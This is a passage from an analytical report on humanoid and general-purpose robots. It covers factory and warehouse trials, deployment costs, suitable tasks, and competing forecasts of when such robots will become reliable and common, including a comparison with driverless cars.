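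| If one attempt was | Attempts per shift | Failures per shift | Repair time | Robots one person could look after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bracket | 960 | 38 | 77 minutes | 6 |
| One tray of ten | 96 | 4 | 8 minutes | 62 |

If the 96% is the success rate for a single bracket, only about two thirds of the ten-bracket trays would be right the first time (0.96¹⁰ is 66%). The robot filled some gaps in the trays by itself, which would raise that share unless the 96% already includes those corrections.

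Two minutes is also optimistic for some mistakes. A person next to the robot can quickly fill an empty slot, but a wrong bracket that nobody notices may reach the assembly line and hold up a car. The German investor site AktienCheck argues in *Mercedes-Benz Aktie* that four failures in 100 are too many for routine production. That is probably right if each failure stops the line, but less clear if someone checks the trays first.

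Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, says in UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* that the remaining 4% will be hard to remove. The number of brackets, the hours, the interventions and any changes to the buildings are not public. The trial's success rate is therefore known but not its workload, the reverse of BMW's trial.

### Carrying totes and turning parcels

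Agility's Digit has a paying customer, unlike the robots in the car factory trials. It has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) for GXO, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker* (2026). GXO pays for the robots as a service instead of buying them, so Agility has a reason to keep them running. Shimel (2026), in *Bodies, Brains and the Real World*, suggests judging the whole industry by whether customers keep paying for useful work that robots do without hidden human help. The GXO contract meets the payment part of that test, but outsiders can't tell whether Digit works without hidden help, because there is no published count of interventions.

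The total of 100,000 totes is modest, since one robot working at the BMW robot's pace of 72 items an hour would move that many in about 1,400 hours, or 35 forty-hour weeks. Totes are also among the easiest objects to handle because they are rigid and come in standard sizes, and Digit's enclosure keeps people out of its way.

Parcels vary more. In an uncut one-hour video, a Figure humanoid turned packages so that a scanner could read their labels. It handled cardboard boxes quickly and roughly but moved plastic bags more gently and spread them out to expose the barcode. Rivière and Denain put its success rate at over 95% and its speed at about a quarter of an average worker's. In February 2026 they rated the task as validated in the lab, because they knew of no robot doing it for a customer.

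Figure has since extended the demonstration from one hour to about 200. The first 64 hours of its May 2026 broadcast, described earlier, averaged about 1,250 packages an hour. The belt was at Figure's own site, so the demonstration was still not a pilot deployment.

A parcel line also shows why a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much work each failure causes. If the robots were still right 95% of the time, they would mishandle about 62 packages an hour at that pace. If each one took a person two minutes to fix, the line would need more than two people to keep up. But a parcel that lands with its label facing the wrong way may not need a person, because a sorting centre can send it round again. Only mistakes such as dropping a bag on the floor need one, and Figure hasn't published how many of those there were.

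### Why cheaper robots don't make deployment cheap

Unitree's average price for a humanoid fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 167,600 yuan (about $25,000) in January to September 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026). Part of the drop probably comes from a change in what Unitree sells, since the 2023 average is based on five robots and many later buyers chose small models such as the G1. eWeek reports that the company's profit margin rose to nearly 60%, so it isn't selling at a loss and has room to cut prices further.

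A partner at the consultancy McKinsey estimates that the robot itself accounts for about $20 of every $100 a factory spends on deploying one, with most of the rest going to safety and installation. If the robot became 72% cheaper, the total would fall only from $100 to $85.60.

BMW's experience shows where the other $80 can go. Besides the barriers and the better network, the project needed early work from the IT, workplace safety, process management and logistics teams, and someone had to connect the robot to the software that coordinates the plant's other machines. A legged robot also needs precautions against falls. Apptronik offers Apollo 2 on a wheeled base partly because that version fits current industrial safety standards.

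Ordinary industrial robots are cheap too. IFR's *Top 5 global robotics trends 2026* values the market for new installations at a record $16.7 billion, or roughly $30,000 per robot. A Unitree humanoid therefore costs about as much as a conventional arm, and few have yet done the same work, so a low price won't be enough to make factories choose humanoids.

How many hours the robot works matters more. If Figure 03's estimated price of $130,000 is a fifth of the cost of deploying it, the full cost is $650,000. Over five years at the BMW robot's rate of use, about 1,500 hours a year, that is $87 an hour before repairs and supervision. At 20 hours a day for 300 days a year, it falls to about $22, which is less than most American factory workers cost. No published humanoid trial comes near that much use in a customer's factory, and McKinsey's one-fifth ratio is an average that may not fit such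 an expensive robot.

In principle, a general-purpose robot could save money by moving from one job to another, if its owner didn't have to pay most of the $80 again. A 5G network can serve both jobs, but a new task needs its own safety assessment and, so far, its own training.

### Too varied for a fixed program, regular enough for AI

A humanoid makes sense in a factory only if cheaper machines can't do the job. A scripted arm is faster and far more reliable than any learned model when every part arrives in the same position. The promising tasks involve some variation, but not so much that the parts, the tools and the order of steps all change, because current models fail too often under those conditions.

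| Task | What varies | What stays fixed | Who or what does it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welding a car body | Almost nothing | The position of every part | Scripted robots |
| Loading sheet metal | How parts sit in the rack | Three parts per load, one fixture | People, with one completed humanoid pilot |
| Sorting parts for each car | The jumble in the bin and the set each car needs | Known parts, standard trays | People, with humanoid trials |
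| Turning parcels label-down | Shape, stiffness and position of the label | One belt and one goal | People, with humanoid demonstrations |
| Wiring the inside of a computer | Cable shape, hidden sockets, tight spaces | The type of connector | People |
| Building work | The site itself, from day to day | Very little | People, with machines for single steps |

Loading sheet metal can nearly be done with scripted motions. Figure itself calls it a classic pick-and-place task, and a fixed arm could probably do it if the factory positioned the parts more precisely. Sorting parts is better evidence of general-purpose ability, because containers and parts shift from one delivery to the next, and a robot that repeats fixed motions will miss some of them. AktienCheck also notes that each vehicle needs a different selection of parts. Even so, the robot only has to recognise a limited set of rigid parts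 and put each in a known slot.

Judging by these trials, robots are still suited to only a narrow range of tasks. They pick up known kinds of objects, mostly rigid, and put them in places the factory has defined. The work rarely requires using tools or fastening parts together. The main exception is the cable work in CATL's battery factory, but the parts there hardly vary either.

Many of these jobs don't need a humanoid. Rivière and Denain conclude that the human shape is rarely the best for industry, and the production robots in warehouses, Amazon's Vulcan and Boston Dynamics' Stretch, are both arms. Legs and a torso help when a robot has to step between racks or pull a trolley through a space laid out for people. Arms bolted in place or mounted on wheels can serve a parcel belt or a row of bins just as well.

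Opinions differ on how much manufacturers would gain from better robots. Rivière and Denain describe one view, that factories have already divided their work into narrow jobs for machines and thinking jobs for people, leaving few tasks that need only nimble hands. The BMW and Mercedes-Benz trials count against this, since sorting parts is common, monotonous and still done largely by people. The opposing view is that flexible robots would let smaller companies automate even if they can't afford a custom production line. Flexible robots have already replaced some fixed equipment in warehouses. Staples Canada, for example, replaced the conveyors in its largest fulfilment centre, outside Toronto, with robots. But a small workshop would use a robot for fewer hours, so safety and installation would cost more per hour of work. Cutting those costs would help it much more than a cheaper robot would.

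Building sites would gain even more from robots, because workers are scarce and productivity has barely grown in decades. They are also the hardest place to start, because the surroundings change every day and a work area can't be kept clear and fenced off for long. Robots on building sites mostly do single steps such as demolition, bricklaying or surveying.

How many more kinds of job robots take on will depend on how quickly they can learn each one. A few weeks of extra training, as at Mercedes-Benz, is worthwhile for a car plant that will sort similar brackets for years, but far too long for a workshop that makes a different product every week.

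## Forecasts of when general-purpose robots will arrive

Forecasts for general-purpose robots range from the end of 2026 to after 2040. Forecasters disagree about how fast robots will improve, and they often predict different events. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called humanoids "a few-years-away problem". Six months later Rodney Brooks wrote that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Huang didn't specify in that remark what would count as solving the problem, so both could turn out to be right, although Scientific American presents them as disagreeing.

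Most forecasts concern one of four events. The first is an initial demonstration, which needs only one robot that can do something once, or in a trial. The second is profitable use in a narrow job, where robots do one kind of work for paying customers and earn more than they cost. The third is a useful home robot, which has to do many chores, with little help, in homes its maker has never seen. The fourth is robots becoming as common as appliances, which would also require huge factories, repair services and prices that most households can afford.

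A technology can take decades to go from research idea to widespread use. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that an idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Even software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. Brooks chose the examples behind these estimates, and some products have spread faster. Most American adults owned a smartphone within about six years of the first iPhone, although smartphones built on decades of work on mobile phones.

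### First demonstrations

Huang also predicted human-level robots for 2026. Robots have passed the human level in sprinting, but not in using their hands, as RoboDojo's real-world tests showed.

In *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki (2026) made the more precise forecast that robotic manipulation could reach human speed and 90% general-purpose reliability in the real world by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, published results are well short of that. Figure's humanoids completed 56% of practised chores in unfamiliar homes, and π0.7 succeeded in 60% to 80% of attempts at new tasks. Scores above 90% come mostly from single, well-practised jobs, and robots are still slower than people at most chores.

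Rintamaki expected rapid progress because developers could expand several sources of training data at once, some of them more than a hundredfold. He cited 1X, which had used 900 hours of first-person video and 70 hours of teleoperation. He was right that the data could grow quickly, and by September Figure's Index collection was adding 900 hours of video every 26 minutes. But reliability was still below 90%, so growth in data doesn't predict well when general-purpose robots will arrive.

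Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble other robots like itself, Hindustan Times reports. He argues that once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous actions, existing AI can chain them into complex tasks. But reliability is the hard part, because a robot that got each step right 99% of the time and couldn't correct its mistakes would complete a 500-step assembly less than 1% of the time.

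In 2018 Brooks predicted that before 2026 nobody would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. In mid-2026 he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that there had still been no such demonstration (Brooks, 2026). Figure's 30-home trial in September is the closest so far, but it tested three chores, not whether the robot could get around a whole house.

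### Profitable narrow jobs

Brooks's ten-year claim is only about humanoids, so commercial robot arms such as Stretch don't count against it. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) gives twelve reasons to doubt companies' promises, including slow grasping, unsafe walking and a lack of practical work. Some of these were already overstated when it was published, since a Figure humanoid had loaded more than 90,000 parts at BMW and UBTECH's Walker S2 could change its own battery.

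Brooks's claim about profit is harder to test. GXO pays for Agility's Digit, but that doesn't show whether the contract covers Agility's costs. Brooks has experienced the difficulty of making a profit himself. His company Rethink Robotics delivered thousands of upper-body humanoids to factories between 2012 and 2018, and then closed.

The research firm Interact Analysis expects humanoid robots to reach a commercial turning point in 2032, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15bn by 2035* (2026). The firm says subsidies, partnerships and small deployments still drive demand. If the firm is right, Brooks will have been at least three years too pessimistic.

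Some people who build humanoids are cautious too. Jacobs reports in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead* that Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics compares two-legged humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s. Smartphones succeeded with the same idea about a decade later. Founders who need investors have little reason to play down their own industry, so their caution carries some weight.

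### Useful home products

Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla would sell its Optimus humanoid to the public by the end of 2027, once the company was confident in the robot's reliability, safety and range of functions. He had earlier suggested 2026 (Visconti, 2026, *From Cybercab to Optimus*). Infobae's *Elon Musk pone fecha a Optimus* (2026) points out that Tesla's documents don't set that date. In October, Musk forecast customer deliveries for late 2027 and cited problems with the hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

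On 3 December he told shareholders to expect Tesla to be making a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). That would leave the company little time to learn from its first outside customers before it expands production.

Musk's earlier forecasts for Optimus were far too high. In January 2025 he said Tesla would build 10,000 that year, but a year later he reported only several hundred, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026). Even shipping in 2027 wouldn't prove that the robot is useful at home, since 1X took orders for NEO while it still needed a person to control it for most chores.

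In 2018, Brooks forecast that a robot able to get around almost any home would arrive no earlier than 2030 as an expensive product and no earlier than 2035 as an affordable one. He now thinks even those dates may be too early. He also expects robot hands in practical use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. A "no earlier than" forecast is relatively safe, because it stays correct if the event never happens.

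AI experts surveyed in 2023 estimated that robots could do 39% of domestic tasks by 2033, according to The Star's *Robots could soon be able to take care of these household tasks* (2023). The figures for single chores included 46.8% for washing dishes, 46% for cooking and 42.9% for laundry. These figures are probably estimates of how much of each chore robots could do, since the 39% is an average across 17 tasks. For example, a robot that only folds clothes would do part of the laundry. The Star instead describes the figures as the share of experts who expected robots to do each chore.

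Forecasting platforms combine many people's predictions. Metaculus (2024) has asked when someone will develop a reliable household robot. It has also asked about sales of humanoid robots for domestic work (*How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally*, 2024) and about a general-purpose robot's price and ability to learn from video (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). A separate prediction market, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, has a 2030 deadline. The bracketed ranges in the table normally cover the middle half of the combined forecast.

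| Question | Forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| "When will a reliable and general household robot be developed?" | August 2032 (April 2029 to June 2038), 53 forecasters | October 2025 |
| "Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?" | 67%, then 49% | January and December 2025 |
| "When will 'Tesla Bots' be available to US consumers?" | May 2029 (July 2027 to June 2033), 161 forecasters | October 2025 |
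| "Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots by the end of 2027?" | 18% | October 2025 |
| Will a general-purpose robot "capable of learning new tasks via video" be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030? | 45%, then 74% with 112 forecasters | October 2025 and July 2026 |
| How many humanoids will companies sell "for performing domestic tasks" before 2031? | 3.47 million, 23 forecasters | October 2025 |

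The two questions about a reliable household robot concern whether someone will have developed one, so a single expensive prototype might count. One commenter on the prediction market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* expected robots to exist long before people could afford them.

The forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Together they imply that companies will sell 3.47 million domestic humanoids before anyone develops a reliable one, which would require millions of people to buy unreliable robots. The sales forecast comes from 23 people and is probably much too high.

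The Metaculus odds of a cheap robot that learns from video rose sharply, but the question doesn't require the robot to be reliable. PrimeBOT already sells robots for about $3,000, and Skild AI's S1 can attempt a task after one video. A product that combined the two might meet the question's criteria even if it couldn't finish a chore on its own. Metaculus lists uncertainty about the resolution criteria among the factors that raise the odds.

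### Robots as common as appliances

Bank of America expects companies to ship 1.2 million humanoids in 2030 and the world to have 3 billion by 2060, with 62% of them in homes, according to Fortune (2026). If each robot lasted ten years, keeping 3 billion in use would take 300 million new ones a year, more than three times the number of new cars sold annually.

Other analysts expect much slower growth. Interact Analysis forecasts just over 700,000 shipments in 2035, while FEV Consulting expects about a million humanoids to be working worldwide that year. Jacobs reports that Musk has said Tesla alone could be making a million a year by 2030.

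Berg Insight forecasts that annual robot shipments will rise from 16,000 in 2026 to 26 million in 2040, according to I-Connect007. The stated growth rate of 63.7% a year fits 15 years of growth, not 14, so the 16,000 may be the figure for 2025. Bank of America's figure for 2026 is 90,000. Forecasts that differ this much for the current year can't give a precise date for mass adoption.

The most extreme forecast is from the chief executive of a humanoid robot company, who, according to Brooks, predicted that 10% of American households would have robots by 2030. That would be about 13 million robots, compared with perhaps a few tens of thousands shipped worldwide in 2026.

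### The record of driverless cars

Forecasts for self-driving cars, a close precedent for robotics, proved too optimistic. The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins write that learning for robotic manipulation now feels like self-driving cars did in 2015, according to Understanding AI. That year Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless car project, said his team was committed to ensuring that his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence in four and a half years. In 2016 Ford said it would mass-produce a car with no steering wheel by 2021. John Zimmer, Lyft's president, expected autonomous cars to provide most of its rides within five years, and car ownership to go "the way of the DVD" by 2025.

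None of this happened on time. Waymo's taxis do drive themselves, as executives predicted cars would, but only in limited areas, and nobody can buy a fully self-driving car that works everywhere. Brooks has kept a list of 20 similar forecasts by executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true by then.

Sceptics made mistakes too. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service appeared to do this eight years early, though he objects that it relies on remote staff. In mid-2026 he also ruled out Waymo reaching 50 cities before 2028, because it would have to grow from ten to 50 in a year. Waymo has since reached 15 markets, up from five at the end of 2025. Another tripling in 2027 would bring it close to 50,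 so he may have ruled this out too soon.

If robotic manipulation is where self-driving was in 2015 and progresses as quickly, it would reach Waymo's present stage in about 2037. One precedent is too little to set a date, but it does show what can cause delays. Like self-driving cars, robots will struggle with rare situations and need people on call. Brooks reports that Waymo pays gig workers about $20 to fix minor problems, such as a door that a passenger left open. Someone might similarly have to enter a home to help a stuck household robot.

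Other differences could make robots arrive sooner or later than the precedent suggests.

| | Driverless cars | General-purpose robots | Effect on robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Can kill at any moment | Often only a dropped towel or misplaced part | Sooner |
| Minimum standard | Must be very safe before the driver can leave | Can start with one easy job | Sooner |
| Variety | One task, with shared rules and road markings | Thousands of tasks, with few shared rules | Later |
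| Controls | Steering, power and brakes | About 80 joints in a full humanoid | Later |
| Training data | Cars can record ordinary driving | Few people had recorded how they handle objects | Later |

Robots may spread faster than driverless taxis did in narrow factory jobs, where the most important difference is probably that their mistakes are less serious. In homes, the variety of tasks probably outweighs robots' advantages over taxis. A taxi company can spend years improving one skill, but a household robot that learns to fold laundry still has to learn to cook.

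### The case for faster progress

Pretraining has already brought large gains, as Figure's trial and Skild AI's one-video tests showed. The most useful measure of progress is how many demonstrations a robot needs before it succeeds in 90% of attempts at a new chore in an unfamiliar home. If that number keeps falling steeply, developers won't have to train robots separately for every job.

Hardware has also become much cheaper. One of Ludovic Righetti's first humanoids cost about $1 million new in the mid-2000s, and a Chinese equivalent now costs about $50,000, Hindustan Times reports. The consumer drone industry helped by creating a market for small, strong motors. The cost per hour of useful, unattended work would be a better measure than purchase price of whether cheaper hardware brings robots closer to everyday use, because it includes repairs and supervision.

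General AI models could speed up robotics research by writing training software, designing experiments and checking results. If they do, benchmark failures should fall clearly faster than the third a year seen on BEHAVIOR. But experiments on real robots still take time, however quickly an AI designs them. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are therefore a poor substitute for robot forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert date of 2050 if AGI arrives this century, but its definition of AGI covers only non-physical work.

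Robots could also learn from their own work. A fleet of 10,000 robots working 20 hours a day would match Nvidia's million-hour collection in five days. If that data helps, robots at each new site should need fewer interventions in their first week than robots at earlier sites did. Most robots aren't yet doing work that would provide such data. The research firm Counterpoint says more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research.

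### The case for slower progress

Once developers fix the common failures, the rare ones that remain are harder to fix. Closed construction zones, for example, still confused Waymo's cars in November 2026. If robots follow the same pattern, the rate at which people have to intervene would stop falling after a few months at a site. No humanoid maker has published enough data to show whether this happens.

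Mechanical wear could delay general-purpose robots even if their software is excellent. One of Rethink's Sawyer robots had run for 35,236 hours when an Oregon factory retired it in late 2025, according to Brooks. Figure's robot at BMW ran for about 1,250 hours and had frequent forearm problems. Sawyer shows how long factory machines can last, but its body was simpler, so humanoids shouldn't be expected to match it yet. Average working hours between repairs would show whether they are catching up.

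Better AI does little to speed up safety approval for walking robots, and ISO's new standard for them isn't due until around May 2028. The number of walking robots that customers use outside enclosures, and the injuries those robots cause, would show whether safety is still holding back deployment.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) considers a future in which robots suddenly become able to do most manual work. Companies could copy the software at once, but they would still have to build the robots. Tesla's Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts, and Musk warned in July that production would be "extremely slow at first". International Business Times cites reports that Tesla planned to reach 2,500 robots a week by the end of 2026, while making a million a year would take about 19,000 a week. Comparing deliveries of working robots with such plans would show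 how much manufacturing slows adoption.

Integration is the remaining obstacle, since installation and safety make up most of the cost of deploying a robot in a factory. The best measure of progress is the number of engineering hours needed to give an installed robot its second job. If setting up the second job takes as long as setting up the first, the owner gains little from a general-purpose machine.

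### If failures kept halving

Suppose that Figure's 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes improves steadily. If failures halve every h months, the time needed to reduce the failure rate from f₀ to f is:

T = h × log₂(f₀ / f)

From 44% in September 2026, the failure rate must halve about 5.5 times to reach 99% success and about 8.8 times to reach 99.9%. The last row of the table uses the pace on BEHAVIOR, where failures fell by about a third in a year.

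| Failures halve every | 90% success | 99% success | 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 | Early 2031 |
| 12 months | Late 2028 | Early 2032 | Mid-2035 |
| 21 months | Mid-2030 | Early 2036 | Early 2042 |

If a household asks for three chores a day, a robot with a 90% success rate would fail about every three days, one with 99% about once a month, and one with 99.9% about once a year. The forecast dates depend much less on the starting success rate than on how fast the failure rate falls. Starting at 80% instead of 56% would bring the dates forward by only about seven months if failures halve every six months, or 14 months if they halve every year.

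This is an illustration, not a forecast, because Figure has published only one trial of this kind, which can't show a trend. Progress could also come in jumps, as it did in that trial, where pretraining more than halved the failure rate.

Later halvings of the failure rate may be harder than earlier ones. In Skild AI's tests, halving the failure rate per step took roughly 3.7 times as many demonstrations. If the same relationship held for household chores, cutting the failure rate from 44% to 1% would take about 1,200 times as much data. A better training method could reduce that amount, but fixing the remaining failures might also require better hands or sensors.

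The dates also apply only to the three chores in the trial. A robot that made beds, folded towels and picked up toys with 99.9% success might still be unable to cook. Confirming a 99.9% success rate for even one chore would take about seven times as many attempts as Figure made for all three, and none of those attempts could fail.
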